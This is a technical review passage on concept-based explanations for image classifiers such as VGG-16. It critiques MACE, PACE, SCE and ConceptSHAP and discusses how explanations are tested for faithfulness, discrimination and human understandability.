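MACE computes its concept maps with Grad-CAM's formula, but uses learned weights in place of averaged gradients. Each concept has its own set of weights, so ten concepts for each of ten classes give 100 maps per picture. To show a concept to a user, MACE enlarges its map to the size of the picture. As with other maps from the same layer, a bright patch over an ear doesn't prove that the ear produced the patch.

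A lion's ear may be on the left of one picture and on the right of another, and the two concept maps will then look quite different. The second part of MACE therefore turns each map into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers that should be the same wherever the ear appears. A small dense network does this, and it has to learn to ignore position from examples. Its training uses a triplet loss:

$$\Big[\,\|e^a-e^p\|^2-\|e^a-e^n\|^2+1\,\Big]_+$$

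Here $e^a$ is the embedding of one concept in one picture, $e^p$ is the embedding of the same concept in another picture of the same class, and $e^n$ is the embedding of a different concept of that class. The brackets set negative values to zero. The loss pulls $e^a$ and $e^p$ together and pushes $e^n$ away.

Kumar and colleagues set the margin to 1 so that different concepts would have orthogonal embeddings, but that margin is too small. Two embeddings of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ have a squared distance of $2-2\cos\theta$. If $e^a$ and $e^p$ are identical, the loss is already zero when a different concept's embedding is 60 degrees from them. Pushing the angle to 90 degrees would take a margin of 2. Concepts can therefore still overlap, and some looked repetitive in the paper's visualisations.

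The triplet loss also compares concepts only within a class. It separates a wolf's ears from a wolf's legs, but it never compares a wolf's ears with a fox's.

The third part estimates relevance. Each concept's embedding gets a list of weights $w_{jk}$, and its relevance is the product of the two:

$$r_{jk} = w_{jk}^{\top}e_{jk}, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j r_{jk}\Big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

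The estimated probability $\hat{p}_k$ should match the classifier's probability for class $k$. The relevances add up to the log-odds of the class. If a wolf picture has three wolf concepts with relevances of 2.5, 1.0 and −1.3, the total is 2.2 and the estimated probability of "wolf" is 0.90.

The published loss for this step is $-\sum f_k \log \hat{p}_k$, where $f_k$ is the classifier's probability. MACE could minimise this loss by giving every class a probability $\hat{p}_k$ of 1 in every picture. Binary cross-entropy also includes the term $(1-f_k)\log(1-\hat{p}_k)$, which penalises high estimates for the wrong classes. Training probably included this term, since Kumar and colleagues report mostly negative relevances for wrong classes.

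The fourth part feeds the concepts back into the classifier. A dense layer takes all the embeddings, 3,200 numbers for 100 concepts, and predicts the output $z$ of VGG-16's first dense layer. The prediction $\tilde{z}$ then passes through the classifier's remaining layers. One loss penalises the distance between $\tilde{z}$ and $z$, and another penalises the difference between the class probabilities they produce. When Kumar and colleagues left out either loss, hiding the concepts had a clearly different effect on the probability of the true class, which they take as evidence that both losses are necessary in MACE.

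The fourth part requires the concepts to contain enough information for the real classifier's last layers to produce the same answer, which makes MACE more than a copy of the classifier with readable inputs. But the relevances come from the third part, which has its own weights, so a concept could have a high relevance and still have little effect on $\tilde{z}$. A more direct measure would be the change in the class margin when one concept's embedding is set to zero and the altered $\tilde{z}$ is run through VGG-16's last layers.

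Kumar and colleagues point out that MACE produces its maps without gradients, which is true once training has finished. But during training, gradients of the loss on class probabilities have to pass back through VGG-16's dense layers, so building the explainer requires the weights of those layers as well as the feature maps.

### The experiment on ten animal classes

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on ten AWA2 classes, including fox, wolf, German shepherd, horse, zebra and tiger, with about 400 pictures per class. They trained MACE on this network for 64 epochs (passes through the training pictures), with ten concepts per class. They also tested MACE on ResNet-50 and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

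Some of the learned concepts made no sense, so they deleted a concept if any of the following was true:

- More than five of the ten pictures with the highest relevance for it belonged to other classes.
- It had positive relevance in more than half of the test pictures.
- Its mask kept 95 per cent of the picture on average.
- It had positive relevance in fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures of its own class.

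They then fine-tuned MACE again and used this version in all their experiments. On Places365, only two or three useful concepts per class remained. They suggest that the classifier needed few concepts because the scenes were so different from one another. The second rule uses test pictures to choose concepts, so later results on the same pictures may be slightly inflated.

The supplement gives an accuracy of 92.7 per cent for "the model" on AWA2 and 96.5 per cent for the ResNet-50 version. It isn't clear whether these figures are the accuracy of the original classifier or of the predictions that MACE reconstructs, but neither measures fidelity. *TraNCE* (2025), a later extractor that also works on feature maps, criticises the field for relying on fidelity alone, because fidelity doesn't measure whether the concepts themselves are consistent with the network's predictions.

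For their main test of faithfulness, Kumar and colleagues hid parts of the picture and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. Hiding only the ears in one picture barely changed the probabilities. They think the network compensated by using other concepts, so they combined the masks of all the concepts and hid all those regions at once. At every threshold for turning maps into masks, hiding MACE's regions lowered the probability more than hiding regions from other saliency methods or from randomly combined activation maps.

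As in OCCAM's tests, larger masks may explain part of the difference. At the same threshold, the union of several maps usually covers more of the picture than a single map. Background concepts often had very high relevance, so the combined mask could include both the background and the animal. Even a comparison using masks of equal area would support the set of concepts as a whole, not the relevance of each one. Hiding the ears, the only concept described as being hidden alone, gave a result close to zero.

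Two other tests mostly confirm that the training worked. A concept's average relevance was higher for its own class than for others, but MACE trains the relevances to reproduce the class probabilities. In ten fox pictures, embeddings of the same concept were closer together than embeddings of different concepts, which the triplet loss rewards.

In the human study, people saw maps from five methods for each of ten pictures and chose the one that best helped them understand the prediction. Two pictures appeared twice, and Kumar and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers changed. This left 41 people and 410 votes.

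| Method | Votes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 198 | 48.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 167 | 40.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 39 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 1.2 |
| Plain gradients | 1 | 0.2 |

MACE received only 31 more votes than excitation backpropagation, which traces a prediction back to the parts of the image that contributed most to it. Each person cast ten votes, so the votes aren't independent, and the lead is less certain than it would be with 410 separate voters. The study measured which explanation people liked best, and people can prefer an explanation that describes the network incorrectly.

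### Why concepts for each class may not separate classes

MACE can explain why the classifier gave some probability to a wrong class. For one picture of a wolf, the second most probable class was fox. Only one fox concept, the legs, had positive relevance. Most of the others had negative relevance, so they lowered the estimated probability of "fox".

But the two lists of concepts don't explain why the classifier chose wolf over fox. The relevances for each class add up to the log-odds of that class against all the others combined. If the classifier gives wolf 0.9 and fox 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and −2.2, and their difference is 4.4. The actual log-odds of wolf against fox are $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. With only two likely classes, wolf's gain and fox's loss are the same change, so subtracting the totals counts it twice.

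The relevances also can't be subtracted concept by concept. "Wolf ears" has a relevance for wolf but none for fox, and MACE doesn't link it to any ear concept that fox has. MACE can therefore list a concept as specific to a class even if the concept doesn't favour that class over a similar one.

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a picture of a zebra, stripes were among the tiger concepts with positive relevance, and the matching tiger pictures also showed stripes. The classifier had apparently learned something about stripes that applied to both animals. Stripes may still favour zebra over tiger, because the zebra's own stripe pattern could add more to the zebra logit than to the tiger logit. We could test this by editing the stripes and comparing the margins.

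In an image of a horse, MACE's "ear and eye" concept for German shepherd highlighted bulges at the front and back of the animal. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the bulges' colour made them look like ears, but this is a guess based on looking at the pictures. A few queries could test it by checking whether the probability of "German shepherd" falls when the bulges are smoothed out.

### PACE and the 72 per cent result

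Two of the same researchers, Kamakshi and Krishnan, developed PACE with Uday Gupta. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), PACE first compresses the classifier's feature maps with a convolutional layer. An autoencoder then maps the compressed features to concepts and back. Its encoder and decoder both consist of convolutional layers, which preserve information about where each feature appears in the image.

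PACE trains a separate autoencoder for each class, so explaining a classifier for all 50 AWA2 animals would take 50 autoencoders. PACE checks whether a picture contains a concept by comparing the concept's vector with embeddings of the picture. The embeddings form a map, so the comparison can also show where the concept appears. For example, a "hooked beak" vector might match only the part of the map near a hawk's head.

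Kamakshi and colleagues built faithfulness to the classifier into this framework instead of only checking it afterwards. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input could use most of its capacity on sky and foliage, which fill much of a bird photograph, even if they had no effect on the prediction. Tying the concepts to the prediction pushes the autoencoder to keep the parts that matter for the class.

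The PACE paper describes its method as the first known post-hoc method to extract class-specific discriminative concepts automatically. MACE had already extracted concepts for each class, so the claim depends on what "discriminative" means. A test would have to change a concept and measure the effect on the margin between a species' score and its nearest rival's to show that the concept separates them.

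Kamakshi and colleagues tested PACE on two convolutional network designs trained on AWA2 and Imagenet-Birds. Their experiments suggested that people could interpret over 72 per cent of the extracted concepts.

This number is the share of PACE's concepts that people could interpret, so it can't be compared with MACE's 48.3 per cent, which is how often people preferred MACE's maps over four alternatives. Neither number measures what the classifier uses. People could recognise a patch of water even if changing it had no effect on the classifier's scores. The concepts people couldn't interpret may also strongly affect the scores, because the classifier's training doesn't require it to use features that people have names for. Leaving those concepts out would make an explanation easier to read but less complete.

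*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) uses the name PACE for an unrelated method that explains vision transformers. This method relies on their patch embeddings and attention weights, so it also needs access to the model's internals.

### One grass concept for three animals

Unlike MACE and PACE, ConceptSHAP learns one set of concepts for all classes. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) treats each concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. The method multiplies the activations at each position by each concept vector and sets small results to zero. A small network then turns the results back into activations, which the rest of the classifier uses to make its prediction. The method trains the concept vectors and this small network together to keep the predictions as accurate as possible.

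They call the result completeness. If $A_c$ is the accuracy with only the concepts, $A_f$ the original classifier's accuracy and $A_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, then

$$\eta = \frac{A_c - A_r}{A_f - A_r}.$$

For 50 classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.02. If the classifier's accuracy is 0.90 and the concepts give 0.80, completeness is $0.78/0.88$, or about 0.89. The formula uses the true labels, so it compares accuracies and doesn't measure fidelity.

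The training also rewards concepts that closely match a group of image patches and differ from each other. ConceptSHAP, the score that gives the method its name, then uses Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts, instead of dividing a class score among regions.

Yeh and colleagues first used artificial pictures in which only 5 of 15 possible shapes affected the labels. People looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape that the patches shared. They found all five shapes with ConceptSHAP's concepts, compared with an average of 3.75 with ordinary clustering and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images. Only eight people judged each method, but the correct answer in this test is known.

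They then explained Inception-V3 on Animals with Attributes, the predecessor of AWA2. The network had an accuracy of 0.9 on the 50 classes. They started with 70 concepts and removed one of each pair whose vectors were almost parallel, which left 53. Many of these served several animals:

| What the closest patches show | Classes for which the concept matters |
|---|---|
| Grass | Squirrel, rabbit, bobcat |
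| Oval head with large, round, black eyes | Rabbit, squirrel, weasel |
| More rectangular head | Bobcat, lion, leopard, tiger, antelope, gorilla |

Yeh and colleagues attribute the grass concept to the animals' shared habitat. MACE or PACE would have had to list grass three times, once for each animal, to explain the same network. A reader who saw only the rabbit's list could easily conclude that the network uses grass to tell rabbits from squirrels.

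A shared concept can still separate some pairs of classes, as the zebra's mane does. For example, grass might raise the squirrel and rabbit logits equally and the bobcat logit by less. If each animal had its own list of concepts, grass would count in favour of all three, but with one shared concept we can compare its effects on the three logits directly.

However, ConceptSHAP's score for a class measures how much a concept helps to recover correct predictions for pictures of that class against all 49 alternatives, so it doesn't make this comparison. Grass might have the same score for squirrel and rabbit and still favour one of them when both are plausible. "Grass" is also only a human reading of the patches, like "snow" in the wolf experiment.

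### SCE and the problem of hidden sharing

The PACE team made a similar change. In a summary of her doctoral thesis in NITC's *To Prospective PhD candidates*, Kamakshi explains that class-specific concepts show how a network represents one class, but related classes, such as gorillas and chimpanzees, often share features. Her second framework, SCE (Shared Concept Extractor), therefore looks for concepts across related classes.

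Kamakshi and Krishnan (2024), in *SCE*, use non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that Herdt and Otero Baguer used to find four concepts per class. If $A$ is a table with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each feature map, the factorisation looks for two smaller tables with no negative numbers:

$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept, described as a mixture of feature maps, and $U$ gives the strength of each concept at each position. Pictures of gorillas and chimpanzees can go into the same table, so one row of $V$ can represent dark fur for both.

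VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 196 positions and 512 feature maps, so the table for 1,280 pictures of a single ImageNet class would have about 128 million cells. To save memory, SCE uses an incremental version of the factorisation, which processes the data in portions.

SCE first finds the concepts, then estimates how relevant each one is to the predictions and whether it encodes colour, texture or shape. The second estimate helps with naming. If a concept depends on colour, for example, "blue" is a better name for it than "head". Leaving these steps until afterwards reduces the computation needed for training. However, the relevance estimates are essential to the explanation, because a factorisation finds patterns that explain the activations, and the largest patterns may not be the ones that affect the class.

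Kamakshi and Krishnan found that networks trained on ImageNet used both genuine and spurious concepts to group related classes and to tell them apart. Only the concepts that tell classes apart can explain why a network ranks gorilla above chimpanzee.

These results suggest that using a separate set of concepts for each class hides the concepts that classes share, and MACE's pruning makes this worse. Kumar and colleagues would have deleted the tiger's stripe concept if six of the ten pictures with the highest relevance for it had been zebras. They would also have deleted a concept with positive relevance in six of ten equally common classes. These rules remove meaningless concepts, but they also tend to remove shared ones, which is partly why the remaining concepts look specific to their classes.

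We could look for sharing in a trained MACE model by comparing the tiger's stripe weights with the zebra's, much as Yeh and colleagues compared their concept vectors. The weights are comparable because those that make the concept maps all apply to the same 512 feature maps. The 32-number embeddings wouldn't work for this, because each class has its own embedding network and the numbers have no common meaning across classes.

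The problem also affects classifiers that use concepts by design. *Bi-ICE* (2026) notes that prototype-based models tested on CUB give each class a fixed number of example parts that other classes can't use, which often produces redundant concepts. CUB invites a lot of this repetition because many of its 200 bird species have nearly the same head. In *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) use patterns in a network's internal units to identify those that serve one class and those that serve several, rather than choosing in advance between specific and shared concepts.

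### What would change with only the class scores

Neither PACE nor MACE can run on a service that returns only scores, although PACE's full name includes "architecture-agnostic" and MACE's includes "model agnostic". The table shows what would happen to each step of MACE if the explainer could read only the scores.

| Step | What MACE takes from the classifier | With only the scores |
|---|---|---|
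| Concept maps | Last convolutional feature maps | Needs feature maps from a substitute network |
| Embeddings | Nothing beyond the concept maps | Works with the substitute's maps |
| Relevance | Class probabilities | Works unchanged |
| Matching the first dense layer | That layer's outputs | Impossible |
| Matching the final prediction | Probabilities and the weights of the dense layers | Needs new final layers that learn to copy the probabilities |
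| Masking test | Probabilities for edited pictures | Works unchanged |

The substitute could be a public VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. PACE's autoencoders and SCE's factorisation could also run on its feature maps. The original classifier's scores for a picture never change, so an outsider could collect them once and reuse them in every training epoch. For MACE's roughly 4,000 AWA2 pictures, this would take about 4,000 queries, as many as RISE needs for one picture. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* notes that the number of times ConceptSHAP, MACE and PACE evaluate the network grows with the number of training epochs. Without reusing scores, MACE's 64 epochs would therefore take about 256,000 evaluations.

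The result would be another surrogate and would support weaker claims. A concept map would show where the substitute responds to a concept, which might not be where the original classifier does. A concept's relevance would show that the substitute's features help to predict the original's scores. Relevance could also be assigned to the wrong one of two concepts that usually occur together, as with the buntings' orange breasts and wing bars. The explanations would no longer support the claim that the original classifier represents either concept internally.

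Yeh and colleagues calculate the completeness score used in ConceptSHAP by passing the reconstructed activations through the rest of the original network, partly so that the score reflects that network's design and weights. Using new final layers would remove this important safeguard, because a high score would then show only that the concepts are sufficient for an imitation of the network.

The masking test would still be meaningful, because it edits the image and queries the original classifier. An outsider could therefore use the substitute to suggest regions, then mask them and measure the effect on the original classifier's margin, with the usual controls for the filler.

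*ConceptDistil* explains a black-box classifier with a surrogate made of two models. One predicts which concepts are present, and the other uses those predictions to mimic the classifier's outputs. The method can be applied to any classifier, but experts in the field have to supply the concepts, whereas MACE discovers its own.

The output-only concept methods OCCAM, Hide and Seek and DiConStruct haven't been tested on VGG networks with animal and bird images. Russo and colleagues tested OCCAM on residual networks and transformers, and Tokas and colleagues tested Hide and Seek on faces and everyday scenes. DiConStruct copied a classifier of CUB birds, but that classifier was a residual network. UNBOX has results for Waterbirds, where the classifier chooses between only two broad groups of birds. LIME and RISE have results on VGG-16 with ImageNet pictures, but they produce regions and leave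 the user to identify the concepts.

MACE's code is public, so researchers could compare it with OCCAM on MACE's ten-class VGG-16 to measure how much access to feature maps helps an explainer. OCCAM would name and remove concepts using only the network's scores, while MACE would extract its concepts from the feature maps. Researchers could then hide equal image areas for each method's concepts and compare the changes in the zebra–horse or wolf–fox margin.

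## Testing whether an explanation is faithful, discriminative and understandable

Hiding equal areas would show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the concepts from MACE or OCCAM influence the classifier. But a faithful explanation can still be of little use if it names a concept that favours the rival class just as much, or if a reader misunderstands it, for example by thinking that a bright patch over a bird's orange breast marks its wing bars. Researchers test separately whether an explanation is faithful, discriminative and understandable, and a bad explanation can pass any one of these tests.

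### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a tester hides the regions of a picture one after another, from the most to the least important according to the explanation, and records the class score after each step. If the score falls quickly, the area under the curve is small, which indicates a better explanation. An insertion curve starts with an empty picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is better.

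The bird photograph with three regions gives a short curve. Its Shapley values rank the head first, the body second and the background last. The score starts at 1.0, falls to 0.3 without the head and to 0 without the body as well, and stays there when the background goes. Each step covers a third of the horizontal axis, so the area is

$$\frac13\left(\frac{1.0+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0}{2}+\frac{0+0}{2}\right)\approx 0.27.$$

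| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, background | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.27 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Body, head, background | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Background, body, head | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.27 |

The areas under the curves depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the concepts. An explanation that gave the head 98 per cent of the credit would get the same curve as the Shapley values, which give it 60 per cent, if both ranked the concepts in the same order. The areas don't depend on the concepts' names either, so an explanation could label the head "tail" and still pass.

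Mask size matters here too. If each concept counts as one step, hiding "parrot" first immediately drops the score to its lowest level. In 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, instead plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, so a large mask also moves the curve further to the right. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts pictures into segments with the Segment Anything Model, the predecessor of SAM 3. It groups the segments by the classifier's activations and weighs each group using the classifier's last layer, so it needs access to the internals. On 500 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, classified by ResNet-50, HU-MCD's concept order did better than ACE's and at least as well as that of MCD, the method it extends.

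### How the fill and the network change the ranking

Suppose the scores in the table came from grey patches. The head-first order does better than the body-first order because hiding the head leaves a score of 0.3 and hiding the body leaves 0.5. If the tester blurs the regions instead, the head is still blue, so the score falls only to 0.8, while the body loses its wing bars and the score falls to 0.6. After the second step both orders have hidden the same regions, so the rest of the curve is identical. The body-first order now does better by 0.07, the same margin by which it did worse with grey patches, although the classifier and both explanations are unchanged.

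Grobrügge and colleagues note that many fill colours aren't neutral and that vision transformers are less sensitive to masks, partly because a transformer can leave out the hidden patches. For convolutional networks, they use a technique that passes the mask through the layers along with the picture, so that activations based only on hidden pixels don't count. Both remedies require control over the network's internals. Someone who can only submit pictures has to choose a fill, which may affect VGG-16 and a transformer differently even if both rely on the same parts of the bird.

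Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman tested the faithfulness of LIME and their own method in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023). Their method groups feature maps that respond to the same places across many pictures and treats each group as a concept. A second step, Ms-IV, shows where the concept is by blacking out smaller and smaller squares and measuring how far each edit moves the picture in a ranking of pictures by class score.

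One test compared LIME and Ms-IV by hiding the regions that each method marked as important in 512 pictures of cats and dogs. VGG-16 changed its answer for only 3 per cent of pictures when LIME's regions were hidden and 8 per cent when Ms-IV's were. Hiding Ms-IV's regions changed the class score more in 72 per cent of pictures, but larger regions would produce the same result. The answer rarely changed, which suggests that both methods left plenty of evidence in the rest of the picture.

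### FunnyBirds and the value of a known answer

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided the filler problem by using computer-generated birds. They invented 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene again without it. The 50,000 training pictures included birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird isn't unusual input for the classifier. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divided the probability equally among them.

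Because they can remove each part cleanly, Hesse and colleagues can measure its effect on the classifier and compare that with the explanation. Their completeness score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- $S$ is the share of a sufficient set of parts that the explanation marks as important, where a sufficient set is enough to identify the species.
- $K$ is how often the classifier's answer stays the same when only the marked parts remain.
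- $R$ is how often the answer changes when the marked parts are gone.
- $U$ is the share of truly unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves unmarked.

$$\text{Completeness}=\frac12\left(\frac{S+K+R}{3}+U\right)$$

An explanation that marks everything scores close to 1 on the first three and 0 on the last, while one that marks nothing scores the reverse. Both get a total of about 0.5.

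Correctness measures whether the explanation ranks the parts properly. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the parts' importance in the explanation and the drop in the class logit when each part is removed, then

$$\text{Correctness}=\frac12+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

Random importance values again score about 0.5, so a correctness of 0.6 is much less impressive than it sounds.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including the output-only methods LIME and RISE on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. LIME's completeness was similar to that of integrated gradients, which was the best general-purpose method on average but needs full access to the network. However, LIME's importance values were not meaningful, so it was better at finding relevant parts than at ranking them. RISE tended to miss relevant parts, and Hesse and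 colleagues suggest this is because its coarse maps locate small parts poorly.

All the methods were weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues think the methods may be unable to convey relative importance, or that a single value per region may be too simple to describe the classifier. The design of the birds may also contribute to the low scores. The parts can be combined in 2,592 ways but there are only 50 species, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the species were chosen at random, removing the tail would make only about 14 per cent of them indistinguishable from another species, and removing the eyes about 4 per cent. A well-trained classifier should therefore stay confident when any one part is missing. The correct ranking of the parts then depends on changes in the logit that hardly affect the classifier's answer.

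### Does the explanation change with the class?

The simplest test of discrimination is to request explanations for two classes and check that they differ. Random maps would pass this test, so it also needs to specify how the explanations should differ. In FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with the pictured bird, with no overlap between the two pairs. Suppose the first species shares the bird's beak and tail, and the second shares its wings and feet. The explanation for the first species should then give more importance to the beak and tail, and less to the wings and feet, than the explanation for the second. The contrastivity score is the fraction of these comparisons in which the explanations differ as expected.

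Random maps score about 0.5 on the contrastivity test, while a method that returns the same map for every class scores 0. The test therefore measures something that the randomisation tests do not.

A method could still score 1 without being able to explain a choice between similar birds. The evidence for the two species in the test is in different places, as it is for the cat and dog in the Grad-CAM study. But the evidence for lazuli and indigo buntings is on the breast in both cases, so the explanation has to distinguish orange from blue. The test also counts any difference in the right direction, however small, and uses a separate explanation for each class. If two species share four of their five parts, an explanation of the margin between them should give nearly all the importance to the fifth.

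Hesse and colleagues used pairs of this kind to study counterfactual visual explanations, the exhaustive search that Wang and Vasconcelos compared with SCOUT. This method swaps cells between the feature maps of two pictures until the classifier's prediction changes, then highlights the places it swapped. On VGG-16, it made an average of 1.65 swaps between places that didn't show the same part, even when the birds differed in only one part and faced the same way. The average was 2.75 for birds that differed in about four parts.

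These swaps change the predicted class, so they would pass a test that checks only the classifier's output. But they are poor explanations, because a person can't learn much from seeing the area around one bird's eye replaced with another bird's neck. VGG-16's coarse feature maps may be part of the cause, since a cell over the neck can contain information about the beak.

### Naming a concept and agreeing on the name

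People may be able to name a concept, agree with others on its name, or use it to predict the classifier's answer. Only the last of these shows whether they have learned anything about the classifier, and PACE's 72 per cent result doesn't measure whether they can predict its answers.

Grobrügge and colleagues recruited 41 people online to test whether they could name concepts and whether their descriptions agreed. Each person saw 15 pictures, five for each of three methods, and matched the highlighted region in each picture to one of five concepts from the same class. Ten example segments illustrated each concept. People also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The researchers converted the descriptions into word vectors to measure their similarity.

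| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept (%) | 70.2 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| Concepts recognised (%) | 67.1 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from the others (%) | 61.0 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

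People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often couldn't tell them apart, so testing recognition alone isn't enough. HU-MCD did best on every measure, probably because its segmentation model was trained on outlines of objects drawn by people. That training makes the segments look sensible regardless of how the classifier uses them. The chance level in the matching task is also uncertain. Grobrügge and colleagues treated 20 per cent as chance and excluded anyone who scored below it, but people could choose up to three concepts per picture.

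### LIME and discovered concepts on VGG-16

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues asked 12 people to label 200 pictures produced by LIME and Ms-IV by writing down which part of the cat or dog was highlighted. Each method produced ten pictures for each of ten concepts, five from VGG-16 and five from ResNet-18. If a method shows a concept consistently, all ten of its pictures for that concept should get the same label.

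For one VGG-16 concept, people saw the muzzle in seven of the ten Ms-IV pictures, while the LIME pictures were split between the chest and the muzzle. For two others, the most common label was the area around the eyes, in six of ten pictures with Ms-IV and five of ten with LIME. With only ten pictures per concept, a difference of one picture means very little.

They repeated the comparison on CUB without human labels, using networks trained to separate 20 species of warbler from 20 species of sparrow. For each concept, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and found the labelled body part nearest the centre of the highlighted area. They counted centres outside the box around the bird as background.

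| Network | Measure | LIME | Ms-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Share on background | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| VGG-16 | Share on the concept's two most common parts | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | Share on background | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | Share on the concept's two most common parts | 0.15 | 0.19 |

On VGG-16, Ms-IV highlights the background less often than LIME but is hardly more consistent about body parts. Highlighting less background is an advantage only if the classifier ignores the background. LIME also benefited from an unusual setup in which it explained one group of feature maps at a time. Someone without access to the network's internals couldn't isolate those groups, so neither comparison shows how well people understand LIME when it uses only VGG-16's outputs.

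In a separate study of Ms-IV alone, 24 people compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained on images of 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. When asked which network's pictures seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs, they picked the ordinary one in 77 per cent of 192 answers. They may have noticed that something was wrong with the other network without realising that it had learned coat colour.

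### Agreement with bird experts

Agreement among ordinary people may be the wrong standard for birds, because beginners don't know which marks separate similar species. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) used marks from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online bird guide. It covered five CUB species that people often confuse, two waxwings and three sparrows, and a paid annotator outlined two to four distinguishing features in 300 photographs. The test itself had no participants.

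DCNE, which needs full access to the network, takes 300 heat maps, each for one unit of a ResNet-34, and compresses them to ten using non-negative matrix factorisation. For each expert feature, DCNE's developers found the map that overlapped it best and calculated the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. DCNE had the second-highest average, behind the full set of 300 maps. Because only the best match counts, a method with more maps has more chances to score well, so DCNE's result with ten maps is respectable.

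A low overlap can have several causes. The guide treats the Bohemian waxwing's two white wing stripes as one feature, but DCNE put them on separate maps. If the stripes are the same size, a map that covers one perfectly still has an overlap of only 0.5. None of the methods matched the cedar waxwing's white undertail well, and Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network doesn't detect it. If so, a faithful explanation should have a low overlap with that feature.

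Under the expert standard, a shortcut can also count as a meaningful feature. One group of DCNE's maps for the cedar waxwing seemed to match the guide's description of the birds perching on thin branches to reach fruit, and Kondapaneni and colleagues count this as meaningful. But if the network responds to branches without a bird on them, it is using the background.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

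In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each to test whether people could use visual explanations. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable, so none of the explanations came from a method that uses only a model's outputs. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions with example patches from the training set.

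In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. The table gives the results for CUB in per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in the agreement task and 25 per cent in the others.

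| Task and type of prediction | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Chose the correct class, classifier right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Chose the correct class, classifier wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Chose the classifier's answer, classifier right | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
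| Chose the classifier's answer, classifier wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, so their confidence is a poor test of an explanation. They also had trouble finding the correct class when the classifier was wrong, but this can happen even when the explanation is faithful. If a network mistakes an albatross for a pelican because of its beak, a faithful explanation will make "pelican" look convincing. It is fairer to test whether people can identify the class the classifier chose. With Grad-CAM, they did so for 53.6 per cent of wrong predictions, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

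BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heat map, so people could in principle identify its prediction by comparing the maps, but they did so only half the time when the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar. They also found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a Grad-CAM explanation and automatic measures of how well the map located the object.

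*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for having people rate vague qualities on fine scales, hiding the activation values that prototype networks use, and sorting the prototypes by class. These objections weaken HIVE's results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for Grad-CAM.

### Probe images and the number of concepts

Many concept explanations depend on a probe dataset, a separate collection of labelled pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained the same scene-recognition ResNet-18 with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods was an output-only linear surrogate.

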